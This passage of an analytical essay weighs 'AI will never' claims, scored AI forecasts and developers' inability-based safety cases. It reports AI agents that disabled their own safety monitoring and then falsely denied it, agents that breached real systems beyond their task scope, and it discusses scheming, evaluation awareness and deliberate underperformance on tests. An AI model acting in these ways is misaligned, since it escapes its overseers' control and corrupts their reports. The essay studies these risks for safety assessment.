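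Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Over the next day, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code compiles, that it proves the right statement, and that every step is valid. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming standard set theory is sound.

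*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky added that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Statements about what AI could not yet do became outdated even faster. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Both statements were fair when they appeared, three months before the proof.

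### How sceptics answered the Riemann proof

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AI could have achieved it alone. Alpöge guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which did not lead to much progress outside chess. He doubts the method will carry over to medicine and business because they have nothing like Lean.

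Much of this is right, and it fits what Marcus wrote in 2022 about combining neural networks with symbolic methods, as well as the advice of Kambhampati and colleagues to pair a language model with a checker. But Lean mainly checks arguments, so Alpöge and Claude still had to find one. And because people can give a language model a checker, its limits when working alone are a poor guide to what people can do with it. The amount of human guidance needed also varies. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

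Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects the methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. He and Marcus agree that progress depends on being able to check the results, but disagree about how much valuable or dangerous work can be checked. AI research can be checked only in part. Developers can measure at once whether a change makes a model better at predicting text, but not whether it makes the model more trustworthy.

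Another reply changes what counts as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say a proof should be something people can understand and share. Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so by this standard AI has not yet proved the Riemann hypothesis.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want understanding as well as certainty. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that extracting the ideas from the code will take years. But defining a proof as something people can understand doesn't save an earlier claim that AI would never prove a great theorem, unless whoever made it already meant an understandable proof. Claude did much of the work that showed the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and most people had that ability in mind when they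 talked about proving a great theorem.

### Staying within instructions

Lovelace also wrote that the Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People often shorten this to "computers do only what we tell them". In one sense that is still true, since a chip carries out the instructions in its program, but nobody writes out an AI agent's behaviour as a list of instructions. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training and on what a user asks for in ordinary language. An agent can therefore follow its program exactly and still do something that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

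By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of this only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

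In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but had no satisfying explanation.

These 19 cases refute any claim that AI agents always stay within their instructions or their test environments. They do not show how often agents stray, because we would also need to know how many tasks the agents completed properly, and OpenAI can publish only the cases it noticed.

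Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago many computer scientists would have called agents breaking out of containment a sign that it was time to panic. He complains that, now that this has happened, some people say nobody ever denied it could, and name a new event that would change their minds. He gives no names, so the complaint isn't evidence against any particular sceptic. One remedy would be to write down in advance which event would count and what conclusion should follow from it.

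### Whether any pause is possible

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The computer scientist Andrew Ng replied on Twitter that there was "no realistic way to implement a moratorium and stop all teams" unless governments stepped in. Others have gone further and argued that competition makes any pause impossible, because a company that stops will lose to one that continues.

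OpenAI has refuted the stronger claim by showing that a leading company in a close race can stop for a while without a law that forces its rivals to stop too. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

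OpenAI's pause doesn't refute Ng's claim, because he was talking about all teams and OpenAI stopped only its own work. An 11-day pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than the six-month pause in the letter, and it doesn't show whether a company would keep its models idle while a competitor overtook it. A better test would be a pause that several companies agreed to and outsiders could verify, or one long enough for a company to lose its lead.

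### What a single success leaves open

A counterexample disproves the claim that AI would never do something, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and the model made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. That is a remarkably high rate for open problems, but someone who read only the published manuscripts would not see the failures.

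*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the gap between occasional and consistent success on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

Consistency on one question is the chance that four answers, picked at random from the six, are all correct. If c of the six answers are correct, there are C(c,4) ways to pick four correct ones, out of C(6,4) = 15 ways to pick any four. A model with five correct answers scores

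C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 1/3

so one mistake in six tries reduces its score from 1 to a third. A family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions, which makes it the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be correct. A model that got 3% of its answers wrong at random would average only about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The models did better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

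The models also make different mistakes from people. About 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading an image. They had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy, but almost always got logical deduction right, where people were least accurate. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore be weak evidence that a model can do another task that seems much simpler to a person. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the answer to a well-known puzzle even though the question had been changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024, so the problem has become rarer but hasn't disappeared.

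The benchmark shows that a model that can do something will not necessarily do it every time. But it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, below the top models' single-try scores, and nobody tested whether they could get 16 answers in a row right.

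### "Never" claims that still stand

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, so no AI ever will. Most of the other claims that still stand do so only because no AI has done the thing yet, or because nobody has said what would count as doing it. Luu notes that Zitron has also said progress towards AGI will never happen. It is hard to see what could refute this, since Zitron could reply to any success that it was not such progress.

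Some people had worried that an AI agent, told to prove a theorem, might exploit a bug in Lean to get a false proof accepted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), a programmer who wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, says that he has "not yet seen" an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. He doesn't say that no agent ever will, and he wrote a checker with a proof of its own correctness partly to guard against the possibility.

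AI has also not settled whether P equals NP, which Aaronson now considers the greatest open problem in mathematics. But it has made progress on a related problem. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that mathematicians had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The conjecture is that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the table's size.

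Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For a table with n rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of (log n)^(1/3). OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with (log n)^(1/4) in place of (log n)^(1/3). Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n, but far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes. The claim that AI will never settle P versus NP therefore remains unrefuted, but supporting it requires an argument about the problem itself, because AI's failure to solve it so far is very weak evidence.

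## Predictions with dates

Nobody can confirm that AI will never do something, but a prediction with a date can be checked when the date arrives. Several people have carefully scored such predictions. The scores support neither the conclusion that AGI is not coming soon, which critics of AI draw from decades of missed dates, nor the conclusion that progress will not slow down, which enthusiasts draw from the many tests AI has recently passed sooner than forecasters expected.

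### Missed dates since the 1960s

Two founders of AI research made predictions in the 1960s that turned out to be wrong. In 1965 Simon, whose prediction of a computer chess champion came true 29 years late, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

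*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. Experts gave much the same dates as everyone else, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to the newer ones. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both say "in about 20 years", their dates probably tell us little about the technology. That is a reason to ignore the dates, but it doesn't imply that human-level AI will arrive later than predicted.

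### Two scorecards

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, and that others would happen no earlier than a certain year or not in his lifetime, which he defines as before 2050. A "no earlier than" prediction rules out an event until the given year.

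Many readers in 2018 found Brooks's predicted dates pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up well and that he was, if anything, "a little too optimistic". For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks judged seven predictions in mid-2026, before they fell due. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He reasons that the taxi company Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Like the argument that nobody can open a 20-gigawatt data centre by mid-2028, this reasoning relies on how long it takes to deploy physical equipment.

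Brooks grades himself more generously where his wording is vague. He predicted that no driverless taxi service that lets passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points would exist in a major American city before 2032. Waymo already seems to offer one, but Brooks puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling this. A stricter judge would not, because language models are a form of deep learning.

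The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Its writers never edit the original wording and publish a reason for each verdict, but they grade themselves. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is 48% if only full successes count. If a partial success counts as half, it is

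(33 + 13/2) / 69 ≈ 57%

A hit rate alone doesn't show how good a forecaster is. Getting 48% right would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance beforehand, and poor if each had an 80% chance. The writers did not give probabilities for their predictions, so nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth, though the writers say most of the events were unlikely.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. This was graded a "hit" because of a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. Many of the misses had the right direction but came too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China within a year, but that didn't happen until about 2022.

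The full list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes five predictions that were mainly about something not happening. One was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Four of the five were right and one was partly right. This is much better than the report's overall record, but less impressive than it looks, because most big changes don't happen in any given year. A related prediction, that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, was wrong, as investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

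One of the nine predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't include a definition of AGI, so whoever grades it will have to choose one after seeing what happened.

### Progress that came early

Forecasters in tournaments give numbers or probabilities, which makes their predictions easier to score. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, and it solved 50%. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge. But they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures, a task many researchers considered a safety problem.

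In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records on other questions) how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said about 9% and the superforecasters about 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

In surveys, AI researchers have predicted some advances too late and others too early. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, the median forecast for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, was about 2050. AI reached that level around 2025. The same researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

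More recent forecasts have also erred in both directions. Forecasters surveyed about the end of 2025 expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, but the best score was 81%. They also expected AGI companies to earn about half the revenue those companies actually earned. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports both results.

### The AI 2027 scenario

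The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. For each of the scenario's many numerical predictions, the group calculated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means that a change that takes six months in the scenario takes a year in reality.

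An early 2026 review estimated that overall progress on AI 2027's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. Some measures were far behind. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Others were ahead, such as OpenAI's yearly revenue, which reached about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion.

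The 65% also depends on how the results are combined. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the writers averaged by category instead. Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. By then it had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain part of the rise.

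Outsiders have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in September 2025 that progress was about one month behind the scenario, and considered the scenario substantially vindicated. But the scenario was only about six months old at the time, so a one-month delay implies progress at roughly 83% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* follows 53 predictions and finds that most of those about capabilities are running late, while those about safety, security and governance have done better.

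If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI will automate coding around mid-2027. At 60%, it will do so in early 2028. Both dates assume that one average pace can describe very different measures of progress. The scenario's final year depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and its writers found that this speedup was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were, partly because they had overestimated its starting level.

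The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. During 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for automating coding later, to late 2029. By April 2026 he had moved it up to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch, which had worked with the scenario's writers on their original timeline forecast, moved its date for superhuman AI programmers from 2032 to 2031 in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

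The AI Futures Project has also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them harder to score. If governments have slowed AI development and AGI arrives later than predicted, the forecasters can say their condition did not hold, and nobody will know when AGI would have arrived otherwise.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The deadline for the 90% prediction was therefore September 2025. The twelve-month prediction can hardly be wrong, because "may" allows for both outcomes.

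Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, but he was answering a question about jobs, so his listeners could reasonably have thought he meant everybody's. If he did, he was badly wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites a survey of 1,129 senior developers from the third quarter of 2025. About 48% of them said AI helped with 10% to 50% of their code, with an average of 23.5%. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, it gave an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that people put into use. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the survey.

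A more charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it held on many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked this that month and estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that staff added to the company's shared codebase. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If one-off scripts counted too, the company's total was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

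Later figures vary for the same reason. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code in May at more than 80%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026), the company's leaders estimated more than 90% when they included scripts and experimental code. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) also puts Claude's share of the company's code in September 2026 above 90%.

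| Whose code, and which code | Prediction checked in September 2025 | Prediction checked in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code written anywhere | Wrong by a wide margin | No comparable figure |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Wrong, at about 50% | Right, if the September figure counts merged code |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Uncertain, perhaps close | Right |
| Code on some Anthropic teams | Right | Right |

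If the May and September figures measure the same thing, Anthropic probably passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke. He had predicted it would take six months at most. His critic in October 2025 expected it to take 9 to 15 months, so even the sceptical estimate was, if anything, slightly early. Someone who concluded in September 2025 that AI wouldn't write most of Anthropic's code for many years would have been further off than Amodei.

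Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. TecStudio also reports a 45-fold rise in productivity, measured by the code each engineer contributes compared with 2024. An engineer who still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 would write about 2% of that code, and AI would write the other 98%. AI's share can therefore pass 90% without AI replacing any of the code people used to write. Anthropic itself warned that an earlier eightfold rise almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

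### Which predictions get a score

Optimists about AI tend to name dates a few years away, so their mistakes soon become clear. Many sceptics name no date. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* found that most of the predictions it did not score were either unfalsifiable or not yet due. Comparing the scores would therefore leave out many of the sceptics' claims, and it would also leave out the most important part of many optimistic forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the rest as open or too early to grade.

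Forecasters also choose what to predict. Brooks nearly included a date by which Bitcoin, then about $13,000, would fall to $200. He left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. That was sensible, but it means his score reflects his judgement only in fields where he felt confident.

Histories of AI quote Simon and Minsky, whose predictions failed memorably, far more often than researchers who made cautious predictions or none, which makes the field seem more confident than it was. Successes can be exaggerated too. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say 86% of his predictions were right, but Dan Luu checked the same predictions against their exact wording and found that only 7% were correct.

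### Missed dates do not rule out AGI soon

Until AGI arrives, every prediction of AGI whose date has passed is wrong, however close AGI may be. Suppose that in 2000, 100 people each predicted a different year from 2001 to 2100, and that AGI arrives in 2040. At the end of 2039, the 39 predictions for 2001 to 2039 would all have failed. The same 39 would have failed if AGI were going to arrive in 2090, so we can't tell from these failures whether AGI is one year away or fifty.

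Confident predictions of AGI within a few years have always failed, so it is reasonable to give a new one a low probability at first. But a low probability doesn't rule the prediction out, and it should rise if there is good new evidence. Simon had only a handful of simple programs to go on, whereas today's forecasters have years of measurements of what AI can do. They could still draw the wrong conclusions about AGI from those measurements, but the failures of the 1960s don't show that they do.

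### Early successes do not rule out a slowdown

The underestimates in the tournaments are also weaker evidence than people often think. They mostly concern test scores a few years ahead, made while companies were rapidly increasing their computing power. If forecasters underestimate the effect of that growth on five tests, they have probably made the same mistake five times. The mistake shows that the trend was steeper than they thought, but not how long the companies can afford to continue it.

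Some results also came later than forecasters expected, including the 2025 SWE-bench score and most of the capabilities predicted in *AI 2027*. Even Anthropic, which expects rapid progress, describes a scenario in which the trend stalls because larger models bring smaller gains or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this unlikely because none of its measurements has slowed yet, but says it cannot rule out a sudden shock to the supply of computing power. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes an immediate slowdown less likely, but this evidence covers only one company over about a year.

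### How wide a range of dates should be

Predicting a narrow range of dates rules out everything earlier and everything later. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive in 2029 leaves only a 10% chance that it arrives in some other year or never arrives. Few forecasters have a record that would justify such confidence. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by about a year and a half in three months. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047.

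The wording of a question can matter even more than new evidence. In the 2023 survey, some researchers were asked instead when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. That difference is a good reason to distrust any single date from a survey.

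The scores better support short-term exclusions about physical products, such as Brooks's, because outsiders can estimate how long factories, permits and repairs take. Software has no such delays, and AI has gone from failing tests to passing them within a year or two. It is therefore much safer to say that robots won't be bathing elderly people in ordinary homes before 2028 than to say that no AI will pass a particular written exam by then.

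## Tests meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Before a company releases an AI model, or lets its own staff rely on one, it has to decide whether that model could cause a catastrophe. One way to decide is to use an inability argument, in which the company argues that the model is safe in some respect because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. This is a much narrower claim than saying that AI will never do something, because it covers one model, or a few, for a period of months.

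Arguments that a model is unable to cause a particular harm are attractive because they hold whatever the model's aims are, and nobody has a reliable way to find out what those aims are. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, so developers rely mostly on experiments, and a finite number of experiments can never completely rule out the harm.

### The steps of an inability argument

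The developer starts with a threat, which is a particular way the model could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the developer's engineers use a model to write most of their software. One threat is that the model secretly weakens the tests for the developer's next model. The developer then works out which abilities this would take. The model would have to carry out a plan over many hours and hide it from the people and programs that check its work. If it lacks either ability, it cannot carry out the sabotage.

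Next, the developer builds harmless stand-in tasks that require the same abilities, and sets a threshold score below which it will treat the model as lacking the dangerous ability. The threshold has to be lower than the level at which the danger begins. This gap, called the safety margin, is needed because models improve between rounds of tests and users often get more out of a model than its developer did.

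METR's "time horizon" shows how large the margin may need to be. It is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes about half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original data showed the horizon doubling every four months. A company that tests its models every six months should then expect the horizon to grow between tests by a factor of

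2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If the danger began at 100 hours, the company would need to set its threshold at about 35 hours, and even that may be too high. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At that pace, the horizon would grow roughly eightfold in six months, and the threshold would have to be about 12 hours. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but someone who wants to rule out a danger should plan for the faster growth.

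### What a run of clean trials allows

Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in each of n independent trials. If its true chance of success in one trial is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore still allow a success rate of 3%. If people go on to use the model a million times in the same way, that is 30,000 events. The true rate may well be zero, but a hundred trials can't show it.

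A bound of one in a million needs three million clean trials, which developers can run if the tasks are short but not if each would take a person days. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a more recent Anthropic model, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. If the model had failed all 38, the bound on its success rate would still have been about 8%.

Rare successes are dangerous when people can keep trying. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of failing every one of a hundred test trials. Someone who uses it to make a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

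The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer runs ten tasks ten times each, and the model either always succeeds at a task or always fails. The hundred trials then contain only as much information as ten, and the upper bound is 26%.

### Why real tests prove less than the formula

Trials also have to resemble the ways people will use the model. If 1% of real uses take place in a setting that no trial covered, the model could do harm in every one of them, which would be 10,000 harmful events in a million uses. Running more of the same trials would never reveal the problem.

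A test's result can depend heavily on its setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Without internet access, the test could not have had these effects, however many times it was run. The 21% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models.

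Tools cause a similar problem. A company may test a model that can only answer questions, then give it a web browser, a long-term memory or permission to run code. The earlier test results are still valid, but only for the version without these tools, which is no longer in use.

Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive its alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

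The worst possibility for an argument that a model lacks an ability is that the model might be underperforming on purpose, since its failures would then not show inability. Running more trials doesn't help, because the model would deliberately fail those too.

Even when a model does something dangerous, people may not notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A faulty set-up had connected them to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The larger scan is much better evidence, but it began by looking for signs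 of internet access, so it would have missed harm that left no such signs.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled people to cause such harm, and used stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

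Requiring two abilities makes the argument stronger, unless both findings of inability are wrong for the same reason. That could happen here, because a model that underperformed on purpose would be likely to do so on both sets of tasks. To succeed, it would need to know it was being tested and hide what it was doing, so the tests are least reliable for a model that has both of the abilities they are supposed to detect.

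*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., April 2026) presents an outside review on which six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months. They looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth, and found two. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

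Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe financial harm, so their objection rests mainly on CrowdStrike. DeepMind could answer that both events were accidents and that its argument was about scheming. But a scheming model might need only one harmful change that passed for an honest mistake, which takes far less stealth than a long campaign of sabotage. DeepMind had supported its premise by briefly comparing models to human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually kept from sabotaging their companies. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy.

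They were more favourable about the tests. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. They also thought the stealth tests overlapped, so the number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was.

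DeepMind's argument covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not make clear whether that meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Google Search. The reviewers also could not tell whether the system included memory and tools, or whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release. They judged the argument by the standards of a real release decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant only to explore a method. Their review gives good reason to doubt that the argument ruled out severe harm, but it is not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

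### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic publishes its own assessments every few months, and its confidence has declined. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company kept its rating at "very low" in February 2026 but raised it to "low" in August.

The February report also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic treated a model's ability in AI research, the field the company knows best, as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had already saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

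METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who all put the chance at 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at zero.

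Five of the 16 employees had first chosen a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and one had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the original report had counted the missing answer as a no. It also thought that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. The wording could also have biased the result, because the question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

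The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 15 people at random, their unanimous answers would be compatible with up to 18% of its staff thinking the opposite. The opinions of a larger sample could also be wrong, because METR had found in earlier experiments that software developers are poor judges of how much AI affects their own work.

METR also rejected the idea that showing Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher would rule out dangerously fast progress. Progress might become dangerously fast if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, even if people still chose the direction of research.

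METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence, but most of it arrived after the release, so Anthropic could not have relied on it when deciding to release the model.

### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, no longer bases its safety case only on the models' lack of dangerous abilities. On misalignment, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

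Several weak claims can add up to a strong case. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has strong covert abilities, a 5% chance that it has hidden aims, and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.004

or 0.4%. But a model with strong covert abilities would also be better at hiding its aims from Anthropic's alignment tests. If the chance of hidden aims were 25% for such a model, the total would rise to 2%. These numbers are only illustrations, since Anthropic states its claims in words.

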